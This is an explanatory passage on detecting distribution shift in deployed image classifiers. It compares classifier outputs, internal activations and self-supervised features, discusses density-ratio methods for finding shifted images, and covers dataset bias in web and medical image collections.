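A deployed classifier already reduces each image to a short list of numbers, the probabilities it assigns to the classes. A two-sample test on these outputs is called black box shift detection (BBSD) because it requires no access to the inside of the model. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the method for label shift. The paper's motivating example is a pneumonia classifier that marks about 0.1% of chest X-rays as positive for months, then 5% during one week in January.

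Under label shift the look of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The classifier is also fixed, so it makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates within each class. Write ŷ for its prediction, p for the reference distribution and q for the new one. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the true classes y. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and, wrongly, 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags

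0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

or 18% of all X-rays. If the flagged share later rises to 42%, the same equation with an unknown prevalence π gives 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.42, so π is 40%. The operator has estimated the new prevalence without a single new label.

The calculation also works for a biased or inaccurate classifier, provided that its confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each prediction for each true class) is invertible. With two classes, this only requires that the classifier flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. Lipton and colleagues proved that under label shift, if this condition holds and every class in the new images occurred in training, the outputs change if and only if the class proportions do. On handwritten digits, their test had more power than kernel tests on the images and came close to an ideal test that used the true labels.

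The proof covers label shift only. Under covariate shift, p(x|y) may change, and the outputs may or may not change with it.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether classifier outputs could also detect shifts other than label shift. They simulated ten kinds of shift on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Three added weak, medium or strong random noise, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images by small, medium or large amounts. One made adversarial changes, small alterations computed to mislead a classifier. Another created a label shift by removing images of one class. The last two combined a change in class proportions with medium rotations, moves and zooms.

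For each kind of shift, they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images, drew batches of 10 to 10,000 images, and tested at the 5% significance level. The table gives the share of shifts detected at each batch size, averaged over all other settings. The first six rows use a separate KS test on each number in the representation, with the Bonferroni correction.

| Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
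|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted label only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Classifier probabilities worked best at every batch size, and anyone who has deployed a classifier that outputs them can add the test with almost no extra work. Using only the predicted label roughly halved the detection rate at 100 images. For example, if fog lowers a classifier's confidence in "car" from 99% to 70%, the label is still "car", so a test that uses only labels would miss the change.

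Raw pixels and principal components performed equally well in batches of up to 1,000 images, but pixels did nine points better at 10,000. This is plausibly because a large batch can offset the strict correction for running thousands of pixel tests but can't recover the information that the components discard.

MMD did no better overall than separate KS tests, which surprised the researchers. It worked best with the untrained autoencoder, with a detection rate of 43% at 100 images and 61% at 1,000, the largest batch they tried with MMD.

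Detection rates varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With classifier probabilities and 20 or more images, the test always detected a batch made up only of zeros, some of them rotated or zoomed. It detected strong noise in 63% of trials with 100 images and in all trials with 10,000. It detected weak noise in 3% of trials with 100 images and in 10% with 1,000 or 10,000, which is hardly more than the false alarm rate the test allows. Each percentage is based on about 30 trials (two collections, three fractions and five random splits), so 10% means three detections.

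Even the removal of images from one class was detected only 40% of the time at 1,000 images, though Lipton and colleagues designed the method for this kind of label shift. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers that class's share only from 10% to about 9%. Across all ten kinds of shift, the detection rate at 1,000 images was 84% when the shift altered every eligible image and 54% when it altered a tenth of them.

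### Inside the network

A classifier's last layer separates the classes, and information that does not help with this tends to be lost before it reaches that layer. MAGDiff uses an earlier stage of the same network. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. MAGDiff records the products before they are added, and Arnal and colleagues call the full table of these products the image's activation graph.

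Adding up a unit's weighted inputs can hide a change in those inputs. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 turns inputs of (1, 1) into products of (2, −1), and inputs of (3, 5) into products of (6, −5). Both pairs of products sum to 1, so later layers receive the same number, and a change from the first pattern to the second cannot reach the outputs through this unit. The two pairs of products, however, are a distance of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 apart.

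The method works as follows:

1. For each class, average the activation graphs of a sample of its training images.
2. For each reference image and each new one, compute the distance from its graph to each class average. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers.
3. Run a KS test on each of the ten numbers, with the Bonferroni correction.

MAGDiff requires no new training and uses the same test as for classifier outputs, so any difference in power comes from the representation. Arnal and colleagues added noise, blur or geometric changes to images from several collections, at six strengths. Averaged over these conditions, MAGDiff had a power of 41% with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for classifier outputs. They warn that the averages themselves mean little, because they chose strengths from almost undetectable to obvious, but the gap between the methods is more informative.

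The gap between MAGDiff and the network's outputs was widest for blur. With 100 digits in each sample and half of the new ones blurred at the greatest strength, tests on MAGDiff detected the shift in 92% of trials and tests on the outputs in 5%. With noise at the greatest strength, tests on the outputs detected the shift in 99% of trials, but with noise two steps weaker they detected it in 18%, compared with 93% for MAGDiff.

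Using layers further from the output helped more, though not always by much. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, MAGDiff was slightly worse than the outputs when applied to the last layer (45% against 46%), but reached 54% on the third layer from the end. MAGDiff did not improve on the outputs for label shift. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because the outputs already summarise what the network has extracted about the classes.

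### Shifts that leave the outputs unchanged

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with added noise are quite different from the images in a hospital archive. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested the same ideas on real medical images, and the ranking of methods changed.

They used two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms from six scanner models, and one of retinal photographs pooled from India, France and the United States. Each had its own classifier, for pneumonia, breast density or diabetic eye disease. They created shifts by changing the mix of images without altering the images themselves, for example by drawing more X-rays of men or more mammograms from a rarer scanner. They repeated each trial 200 times.

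On the X-rays, classifier outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of female patients, which is no better than the false alarm rate. On mammograms, with 250 examinations of four images each, classifier outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners.

The alternative was an MMD test on the features of an image encoder, reduced to 32 principal components. It detected at least 80% of the same scanner shifts with every encoder except one with random weights. The choice of encoder mattered more for subtler shifts. The network inside the disease classifier and a network trained to sort ordinary photographs into ImageNet categories had both learned from labels. Neither detected a fall from 44% to 25% female patients in one of the X-ray collections, even with large batches.

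Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, did much better. Roschewitz and colleagues trained theirs with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. To do this well, the network has to represent many properties of a picture, not just those that separate a fixed set of classes. These encoders detected on average 85% of the changes in patient gender with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. An encoder trained only on ordinary photographs was sometimes better than one trained on medical images of the same type, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

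For changes in disease prevalence the ranking reversed. Outputs were best, while feature tests on average detected fewer than half of these shifts even with 1,000 images. The shorter version that Roschewitz and colleagues published in 2025 gives an example from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, with 1,000 images:

| Shift in PadChest | Classifier outputs | Self-supervised features |
|---|---|---|
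| Disease prevalence | 100% | 65% |
| Patient gender | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

*Failing Loudly* and the medical trials reached different conclusions about outputs largely because they tested different shifts. Rotation, heavy noise and adversarial changes make a digit or a lorry harder to recognise, so they alter the output probabilities of a network trained to recognise them. Adding more X-rays of men doesn't make any image harder to read, and a pneumonia classifier may give much the same range of outputs for both sexes. Outputs tend to reveal only the shifts that affect the classifier's task. The weak noise in *Failing Loudly* and the blur in the MAGDiff trials fit this pattern. *Failing Loudly* also didn't test a self-supervised encoder, so it compared the outputs with weaker alternatives.

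The scanner row shows that the rule is a matter of degree. Changing the mix of scanners altered the pneumonia outputs enough that the shift was detected 75% of the time, presumably because scanners differ in contrast or sharpness, which the classifier partly relies on.

A shift that leaves the outputs unchanged can still matter. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of men and 10% of women, but 90% of its flags are right for men and only 60% for women. If the share of women doubles, the distribution of outputs stays the same, but more of the flags will be wrong.

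Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two tests in a detector they call Duo. For a classifier with C classes, it runs C KS tests on the outputs and one MMD test on self-supervised features, and applies the Bonferroni correction to all C + 1 p-values. With 1,000 images, it detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

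Arnal and colleagues had less success when they combined MAGDiff with the classifier outputs, and they attributed this to the correction for multiple testing. Their combination doubled the number of tests from 10 to 20. Duo adds only one test, so the threshold per test for a two-class classifier drops from 0.025 to 0.017.

### What self-supervised encoders leave out

A reviewer of the conference version asked whether a self-supervised representation might miss some properties of the images. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that such encoders are not tied to one task and store a general summary of the image, including the patient's gender and the scanner, and that all their self-supervised encoders had outperformed the supervised ones on covariate shifts. This supports their choice of encoder for the shifts they tested but leaves the reviewer's question open for other shifts.

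Small local changes are a clear example of information that a representation can lose. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five large pretrained encoders, some self-supervised and others trained on images with text. They made tiny alterations to X-rays from three collections, one of which was to blur an 8 by 8 pixel patch in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. They then trained a linear classifier to tell altered images from clean ones, using only the single vector with which each encoder summarises the whole image.

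The classifier's AUC was 0.50 to 0.52. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. The encoders first compute a separate vector for each small patch of the picture, and a classifier on the vectors from the altered spot reached an AUC of about 1. The changes were therefore detectable in the patch vectors but were lost when the network merged them into one summary. If one patch in a thousand changes, the average over all patches changes by a thousandth as much.

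The same thing happened with real disease, in a collection where radiologists had outlined each abnormality. Identifying lesions from the summary vector gave an AUC up to 0.24 higher for large lesions than for small ones. With vectors from inside the outline, the AUC was at least 0.90 for every combination of model and lesion type.

Muthyala and colleagues did not test for shift, and a two-sample test can detect differences that a linear classifier misses. But their classifiers learned from tens of thousands of images, so a test on a few hundred summaries is unlikely to do better. An operator worried about small local changes, such as a scratch on the lens or a rise in small nodules, could compare patch vectors instead. Choosing which patches to compare would be difficult because the operator, unlike the researchers, would not know where the change was.

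Training can also remove a type of information entirely. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for traces of how a picture was taken and processed. They varied the JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing of photographs, often too slightly for a viewer to notice, and trained a linear classifier to identify the treatment from the representation. The classifier's accuracy was often above 80% with encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions. Self-supervised encoders generally kept the least information about the treatment.

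The likely reason is how self-supervised networks are trained. Training typically crops, recolours and blurs the pictures and rewards the network for representing the altered copies alike, which in effect teaches it to discard those differences. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-matching model with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations reduced the traces.

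This finding is compatible with the success of self-supervised encoders on scanner shifts, although the two seem to conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test a caption-matching model. Their supervised encoders all used an older design, ResNet-50, whereas the supervised encoders that kept most traces in Ramos and colleagues' study mainly used a newer one, ConvNeXt. Medical scanners may also differ in more than compression or sharpening. When Ramos and colleagues tried to recover the make of the camera instead of the processing, the gap between types of encoder narrowed.

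An encoder that preserves every detail can cause unwanted alarms. With a CLIP-type encoder, for example, a slight increase in an archive's JPEG compression may be enough to trigger one. The right encoder depends on which changes are likely and which ones matter. An operator can test an encoder beforehand by applying those changes to reference images and counting the detections.

Detectors that score images one at a time can struggle with slight covariate shifts even when the representation is rich. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compared a broad set of these detectors on the features of a modern vision transformer, and their performance improved only when the shift was large.

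### Telling covariate shift from prevalence shift

Outputs and features respond to different shifts, so an operator can use them together to identify which kind has occurred. Outputs alone are not enough. In the example above, the share of flagged X-rays rose from 18% to 42% because prevalence rose from 10% to 40%. A new scanner that makes the classifier wrongly flag 37% of healthy patients instead of 10% would also raise the share to 42%, with no change in prevalence.

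The usual remedy for label shift is to recalibrate the outputs to the new prevalence. Here, that would raise every patient's predicted probability of pneumonia when the scanner has already caused too many flags. Software that makes images from different scanners look alike can correct the scanner problem, but it doesn't adjust the outputs for a real epidemic.

Roschewitz and colleagues built a procedure that separates these cases without new labels. (Their 2024 text defines label shift as leaving p(y|x) unchanged, a slip for p(x|y) that they corrected after a reviewer queried the definition.) The steps are:

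1. Run Duo. If it finds no significant difference, stop.
2. Estimate the class proportions in the new images. The method looks for proportions that, once used to reweight the new images, make the classifier's average predictions match the known proportions in the reference set.
3. Draw a new sample from the reference set, whose labels are known, with the estimated proportions.
4. Compare the self-supervised features of this adjusted reference set with those of the new images. If they no longer differ significantly, the verdict is prevalence shift.
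5. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, and the outputs decide whether it is alone. If the outputs differed before the adjustment and no longer do, the verdict is a mixed shift. Otherwise it is covariate shift only.

Suppose 4% of a hospital's reference X-rays show pneumonia, and the method estimates 20% in the new batch. The operator redraws the reference set so that 20% of it shows pneumonia. The two sets should now match if sick and healthy lungs look as they did before, but their features will still differ if the new batch also came from a different scanner.

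The procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For scanner shifts, accuracy with 500 images (or 250 mammogram examinations) was above 80% in every condition and averaged 89%. For changes in patient gender, it was above 90% in all conditions but one. Accuracy was lower for mixed shifts, averaging 85% with 1,000 images and ranging from 100% for scanner and prevalence shifts in the retinal photographs to 75% for gender and prevalence shifts in PadChest.

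Steps 2 and 4 can both lead to a wrong verdict. Step 4 treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference, so with a small batch it can mistake a mixed shift for a plain prevalence shift. Step 2 assumes that each class looks the same as before, which may be false with a new scanner, and the adjustment can then go wrong. With the scanner that causes false flags, a method that counted flags would estimate a prevalence of 40% when the truth is 10%. The redrawn reference set would then have the same share of flags as the new batch, but its features would still differ, so the verdict would be a mixed shift although prevalence had not changed. Using the full range of output probabilities makes this less likely but still possible. A reviewer raised essentially this objection, that changed outputs might reflect poor generalisation instead of a new prevalence. The accuracy figures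 are reassuring for the shifts in the trials, but a scanner that distorts the outputs more severely could give worse results.

The procedure can also classify the shifts it finds in only three ways. X-rays showing a disease absent from training would probably still differ from the reference set after the adjustment, and would be classified as covariate or mixed shift. A classification of covariate shift also doesn't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. To tell these apart, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records such as scanner model and patient age, where the hospital keeps them.

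## Finding out what changed and exposing biases in the training data

After a test detects a shift, the operator still has to find out what changed. A domain classifier can help by identifying the images that account for the result.

### From a classifier's score to a density ratio

Let D(x) be the domain classifier's estimate of the probability that image x comes from the test set. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of training and test images, so that each origin has a probability of ½ before anyone looks at the picture. For the best possible classifier, Bayes' rule gives

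D(x) = ½ p_test(x) / [½ p_test(x) + ½ p_train(x)] = p_test(x) / [p_test(x) + p_train(x)]

The probability that the image comes from the training set, 1 − D(x), has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels it:

p_test(x) / p_train(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

The left-hand side is the density ratio. The operator gets it without estimating either density, which would be very hard for images with thousands of pixels.

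Suppose 5% of the faces in a training set and 40% of the faces in the test set wear sunglasses, and the sets are otherwise alike. A face with sunglasses is 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely in the test set, so its score is 8/9, or 0.89. A face without them has a ratio of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 and a score of 0.39. The best classifier assigns every face with sunglasses to the test set and every other face to the training set. It is right for 40% of the test faces and 95% of the training faces, an average of 67.5%. A larger network could not do better, because the sets don't differ in any other way.

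A classifier trained to tell new images from old ones can have low accuracy even when a small group has changed a lot. If sunglasses had gone from 0.1% of faces to 1%, a tenfold increase, the best possible accuracy would be only 50.45%. A test on that accuracy would need about 76,000 held-out images to reach 80% power. A classifier that had learned the difference would still rank the faces with sunglasses as the most likely to be new.

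If there are ten times as many training images as test images, the operator has to multiply D/(1 − D) by 10. Networks are often overconfident, which distorts the ratios but affects the ranking less, since the ratio always rises with D. As in the test itself, the operator should rank only held-out images.

### Estimating the ratio directly

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) skips the classifier and fits the ratio itself. It looks for a function r(x) that turns the training distribution into the test distribution by reweighting, so that r(x) p_train(x) is as close as possible to p_test(x). A neural network can learn r by minimising

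L = (average of r over training images) − (average of ln r over test images)

The second term rewards high ratios on test images. The first penalises high ratios on training images, which stops r from growing without limit. In the sunglasses example, faces with sunglasses contribute 0.05r − 0.40 ln r to the loss. The slope of this, 0.05 − 0.40/r, is zero at r = 8, the correct ratio.

Olson and colleagues compared KLIEP with other ways of finding shifted images. They created 80 shifts in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, by removing faces either with or without a given attribute from the training set. KLIEP ranked the shifted images with an average AUC of 0.80 when it used features from a network trained on ImageNet, but only 0.57 when it used raw pixels. The representation therefore mattered as much for finding shifted images as it does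 for testing whether a shift has occurred.

Conventional outlier scores barely beat guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55, probably because faces with glasses are more common in the test set but not unusual in themselves. A high density ratio means the training set has too few images of that kind, so sorting images by this ratio puts under-represented groups first.

### How well people can name the shift

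A person still has to look at the top-ranked images and work out what they have in common. Olson and colleagues tested 60 people, recruited through university mailing lists, on shifts hidden in CelebA. In the first shift set, the test images included glasses, smiles and neckties that the training images lacked. In the second, the hidden attributes were hats and facial hair. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes for each set and could name up to five differences.

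The interface showed similar training and test images side by side, sorted by density ratio. The researchers varied how the software measured similarity, using either ImageNet features or features learned by the KLIEP network. They also varied whether participants started from one high-scoring image and its nearest neighbours or from a ready-made cluster of images. Each person used one type of feature throughout and a different workflow for each shift set, so each combination had 15 people.

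In the table, precision is the share of a participant's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the hidden shifts that the participant found.

| Features and workflow | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Density ratio, clusters | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
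| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, clusters | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Density-ratio features with nearest neighbours gave the best result in every column. The clearest gain was for smiles, which 13 of 15 people found with this combination, compared with 6 of 15 using ImageNet features with nearest neighbours. Under every condition, almost everybody found the hats and at most 4 of 15 found the neckties.

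With groups this small, the size of the gain is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference on smiles runs from 16 to 77 percentage points. The paper also reports 30 one-tailed tests. Six have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, but none is below 0.0017, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction. With density-ratio features, more people found the glasses using clusters (11) than using nearest neighbours (7), but the one-tailed test could only detect a difference in the opposite direction and gave a p-value of 0.97.

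The paper states that nearest neighbours raised precision on the first set by at least 0.37, but this is true only with density-ratio features. With ImageNet features, the gain was 0.07. The evidence supports the winning combination as a whole, but it is too limited to show how much each part contributes. Every participant saw a real shift, so the study also can't show how often people would think they saw a shift between two sets that differ only by chance.

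### The sixes in MNIST

The official division of the MNIST digits into training and test images is supposed to be random, but Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the two sets. Many of the images that their domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. When they compared the average six from each set, they found that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred.

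A Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 tests, one per pixel. The researchers chose the sixes after seeing the ranking, so strictly the threshold should also allow for the nine other digits they might have chosen, but the p-value is below that stricter threshold too. The researchers judged the shift harmless to the accuracy of a digit classifier.

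Their other detectors were less useful for this purpose because they compare whole distributions and do not score single images. The researchers tried to find the images whose removal would raise the p-value most, but described the results as unremarkable.

### Naming the dataset

The same method can expose biases in entire collections. If two collections were both fair samples of the visual world, no classifier could tell them apart. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a simple classifier on images from 12 widely used collections, and it identified the source of new images significantly more often than chance. They also found that a model trained on one collection did poorly on the others. "Bias" here means that a collection represents the world badly, so a set of pictures of indoor furniture can be extremely biased even if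 it is free of social prejudice.

Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, a set of photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

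To check that the network was not just memorising, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three "datasets". On small samples, a network could learn the origin of every training image, but on new images it scored about 33%. The 84.7% therefore reflects real differences between the collections. These differences also affected networks trained without labels. The researchers trained one such network on each of six collections, and each had its lowest error on new images from its own collection. Training on a mixture of all six, with the total number of images unchanged, gave the lowest average error.

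In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the cues that show which collection an image came from. They converted every image to a form that keeps only one type of information and trained a new classifier on the converted images.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
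| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The result for captions is the strongest evidence that the collections differ in what they depict, because a sentence like "a mug on a white background" contains little about file formats or camera settings. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and its images are darker. DataComp has many single products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because DataComp's makers filtered for images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object each.

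In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that most of the classifiers' accuracy at telling the collections apart comes from differences in image size. Resizing a picture to the network's input size leaves faint traces of its original resolution, and the collections contain images of different sizes. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained classifiers 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing and measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it, which blurs the traces, cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

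Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89% for classifiers trained on only the difference between each image and a resized copy of it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because resizing changes an image most at the edges of objects, so the difference image still contains their outlines.

To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used a self-supervised encoder to group the images into three clusters, without using the collection labels. The clusters matched the collections with only 47% accuracy, and finer clusters matched no better. They conclude that the collections hardly differ in content, but clustering can miss large differences. In the sunglasses example, an algorithm set to find two clusters might well separate men from women. If both sets had the same proportion of women, the clusters would match the sets no better than chance, despite the eightfold difference in sunglasses.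 A linear classifier on the same encoder's features identified the correct collection 67% of the time, close to the figure for captions.

Resolution and content both seem to contribute to the difference. A difference in resolution is a change in p(x) and may well affect a deployed model, but collecting more varied pictures would not fix it. Anyone using a domain classifier to look for missing subjects should therefore first bring both sets to the same resolution and file format, then check whether their captions also differ.

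### Hospital cues in X-rays

Such traces can be harmful in medicine. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a network could almost always identify the hospital system that had produced a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was far more common in one of their hospital systems than in the others, so a network trained to find pneumonia could gain accuracy by recognising the hospital system.

Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. At one, 30% of patients have pneumonia, and at the other, 1% do. A model that predicts pneumonia only from which hospital took the X-ray would reach an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled images, but within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

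*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the "Name That Dataset" test to large public collections of chest X-rays. Networks again named the source with high accuracy, but they used different cues than in web photographs. They relied on brightness and texture, and anatomy hardly mattered. Scrambling the images, which destroys the shape of the lungs, had little effect on accuracy. A radiologist who inspects the top-ranked images may therefore see only normal-looking chests, so the scanner records may be a better place to look.

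### Describing the difference in words

Looking through thousands of pictures is slow, and language models can now suggest what to look for. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced a method called VisDiff, which works in two stages:

1. Draw 20 images from each set and have one model write a caption for each. Give the captions to a language model (GPT-4) and ask how the two groups differ. Repeat this with new samples to collect more suggestions.
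2. Check every suggestion on all the images. CLIP, the encoder that matches pictures to text, measures how well each image fits the description. The score for a description is the AUC with which this fit separates the two sets, and a significance test removes suggestions that separate them no better than chance.

In the sunglasses example, the description "a face with sunglasses" would score 0.675 if CLIP recognised sunglasses perfectly. The second stage is essential because a language model that sees only 20 captions from each set will readily propose differences that exist only in those samples.

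The researchers tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets with a known difference. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, its first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five answers was right 80% of the time. Every image in these sets fitted its set's description, which is seldom true of real sets. When the researchers mixed the sets so that a description fitted 70% of one and 30% of the other, the first answer was right 49% of the time.

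They then compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a remake on which models are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate. The top description for ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible, because ImageNet's pictures all date from before 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. Among pictures of dining tables, ImageNetV2 had more "people posing for a picture".

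A description of how two datasets differ can be true without explaining why accuracy fell. Dunlap and colleagues found that two standard networks were about three to four percentage points less accurate on ImageNet pictures that include people. Even if every picture in ImageNetV2 showed a person and none in ImageNet did, a gap of that size would explain less than a third of the loss in most cases. Recht and colleagues had removed almost all of the loss by choosing easier images, and how easy an image is to classify is hard to describe in a caption.

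Captions also leave out much of what matters for covariate shift, such as slight blur or a change in contrast. Dunlap and colleagues warn that VisDiff is far from certain to find every meaningful difference and that a person should always interpret its output. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) improves the first stage by replacing the separate captions with a structured description of each set as a whole, which produced better answers than VisDiff in five of six comparisons.

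### Biases that both sets share

All these methods compare two sets, so they cannot find a bias that both sets share. If 5% of the faces in each set wear sunglasses, the density ratio is 1 and the domain classifier does no better than chance, even if 40% of the people the system will eventually photograph wear them. Similarly, randomly splitting the pooled X-rays gives both parts the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so no test would detect a shift, and the model that ignores the lungs would keep its AUC of 0.78.

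Many benchmarks have a hidden bias of this kind. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a study in which networks were given only small patches of background from pictures of objects. A person could not interpret the patches, but the networks classified them correctly more often than chance in every benchmark. The effect was strongest for objects photographed under controlled conditions, even though those backgrounds might be expected to reveal the least. This shortcut also raises accuracy on the official test images, because they have the same backgrounds.

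Skin tone in dermatology is a more serious case. HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, shows mostly light skin. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a melanoma classifier on part of it. On held-out images from the same collection, the classifier's accuracy was 84.8%, and a check for unfamiliar images passed 93% of them, close to the intended 95%. On 100 images of darker skin from another archive, accuracy was 64%. Testing on the original collection could not have revealed this drop because its test images were also mostly of light skin.

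Finding a bias common to both sets requires information from outside them. An operator can compare each group's share of the training data with hospital records or a census, if the images have reliable group labels. Attia and Mukherjee tried to estimate skin tone automatically from the colour of the skin around each lesion, but had to give up because many images were classed as dark due to shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

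Editing images can also expose a shared bias. Attia and Mukherjee kept 150 lesions unchanged and repainted the skin around them in six tones. The surrounding skin should not affect the diagnosis, but the classifier's output changed in 19.8% of cases. Retraining it on images with repainted skin reduced this to 5.4%. However, the retrained classifier was still only 66% accurate on the real images of darker skin, barely better than the original. Removing most of the classifier's dependence on skin tone did not make up for the missing images.

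### When an alarm leads to exclusion

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduce Detectron, a test for shifts that a classifier may not handle. They applied it to a model trained on light-skinned celebrities from CelebA, and it quickly raised an alarm on images of people who were not light-skinned. An operator who learns that a model is unfamiliar with some group can collect more images of that group or stop using the model on it. Ginsberg et al. raise the concern that operators may choose the second option, which is cheaper.

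The effect of a correct alarm depends on how people respond to it. Ginsberg and colleagues imagine a model from hospital A that passes the covariate shift test at hospitals B and C but fails it at D. Patients at D may then receive worse care than patients at the other hospitals. They write that the test should not be used as an excuse for not collecting more diverse data.

In the dermatology trial, the check for unfamiliar images flagged 37 of the 100 pictures of darker skin. Some may have been unfamiliar because they came from a different camera or clinic, since the archive draws on many centres. Leaving out the 37 raised the classifier's accuracy from 64% to 81%. Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for images so unlike its training data.

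This is a reasonable explanation of why the model failed, but following it as a rule for using the model would leave more than a third of these patients without a diagnosis, even though it was possible to classify the images. Judging by the figures, the classifier was right on only 13 of the 37. Another classifier, trained on about 7,000 images from the same light-skinned collection instead of about 1,500, was right on 28.

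## Telling changed appearance from new kinds of content

A two-sample test can raise an alarm for either covariate shift or semantic shift, but a classifier should handle them differently. In covariate shift, the classes are familiar but their appearance has changed. A classifier trained on light skin should still try to diagnose a melanoma on dark skin, and an animal classifier should still label a blurred dog as a dog. In semantic shift, the image shows something absent from training, such as a disease or animal the classifier never learned. None of its answers can be right, so the animal should be flagged and the picture of the disease sent to a doctor.

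### Why the images alone cannot settle it

Suppose a classifier learned to identify moth species from photographs of pale specimens, and dark moths start to appear in the new images. They might be a dark form of a species in the training data, or a species that was absent from it. If the photographs would be identical in either case, a test that uses only the photographs can't distinguish the two explanations. If such a test flags a new species in 90% of batches, its detection rate and its false alarm rate are both 90%. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

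Telling changed appearance from new content requires an assumption about which differences matter, for example that colour varies within a moth species but wing shape does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) makes this assumption explicit. It divides an image's attributes into semantic attributes, which determine the label, and covariate attributes, which can vary without changing it. The division depends on the task. Beak shape is a semantic attribute for a classifier that names bird species, but a covariate attribute for one that only tells birds from aircraft.

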